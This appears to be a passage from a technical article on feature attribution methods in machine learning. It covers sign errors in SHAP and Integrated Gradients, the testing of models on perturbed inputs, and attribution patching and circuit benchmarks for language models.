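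A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over simple models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the average of $x^n$ over the baseline inputs is between 1/2 and 1. This requires a further condition that the proposition omits, such as baseline inputs that average zero. Without it, the signs can disagree much less often, as with a single baseline of 0.8 and $n = 2$, where they disagree in only about 2% of cases. With a single baseline of zero, they disagree in about 15% of cases for $n = 2$ and 30% for $n = 10$. How misleading the sign is therefore depends on the baseline, but it can be a serious problem even for simple curves.

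For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test inputs. Five of the datasets were tables, on subjects such as wines and credit approvals, and three were image collections. They tested whether the scores correctly indicated which direction of change in a feature raised the output, and which features the network was unusually sensitive to. To obtain the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output.

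SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results therefore do not count against axiomatic methods in particular. They also concern changes to single pixels, which few people want explained.

Integrated Gradients was designed to divide the difference between two outputs among the input features, and its scores do that correctly for every function in the table. As with the two investments, a feature's contribution is not the same as the output's sensitivity to it, but users do confuse the two. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. The third function in the table could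 lead to the opposite mistake, because a feature that has no effect near the input gets a large score.

Deep Taylor Decomposition falls outside the theorem because its scores sum to the output rather than to a difference from a fixed baseline. It cannot answer the loan applicant's question either. None of its scores is negative, so their signs don't show whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output. In the example neuron, the w²-rule gives $x_2$ a score of 0.4, although increasing $x_2$ lowers the output.

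Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the question is whether moving a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five runs at random points detect such a feature about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that may change together, the same approach takes about 20,000 runs, and this grows exponentially with the number of features.

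### Components inside language models

Researchers apply attribution methods to the internal components of language models, such as neurons, as well as to the words of a prompt. For a component, they can define the correct attribution by intervention. They run the model on a prompt, replace the component's activation with its value from a second, counterfactual prompt, and record how the output changes.

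Doing this for every component takes too long in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by the gradient. Up to its sign, this is gradient × input with the counterfactual activation as the baseline, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a component's activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and the output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$. Replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1. The gradient is 0 at the original prompt and 1 at the counterfactual prompt, so the estimates are 0 and −2 respectively. Averaging the gradient over the line between the two activations, as Integrated Gradients does, gives the correct −1.

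*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe et al., 2025) is a benchmark for such methods with four tasks and five models. One part tests whether a method can find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the components did best on this part.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies the two best attribution methods on the benchmark. One uses the plain gradient at the original prompt, and the other averages gradients as Integrated Gradients does, so a method can do well there without satisfying the axioms. The paper also applies relevance patching to Llama 3.1 models, replacing the gradient in each method with a modified backward pass. Like the LRP rules of Ali and colleagues for transformers, this pass treats some input-dependent quantities as constants. The paper judges a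 method by how closely its circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour on the task, over a range of circuit sizes.

This design avoids judging by eye and makes plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP directly comparable, since only the backward pass differs. It still depends on the choice of counterfactual, which is similar to the choice of baseline. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a counterfactual about Italy picks out components that distinguish countries, while one about the currency of France picks out components that distinguish capitals from currencies. A method can accurately identify one of these circuits without identifying the other.
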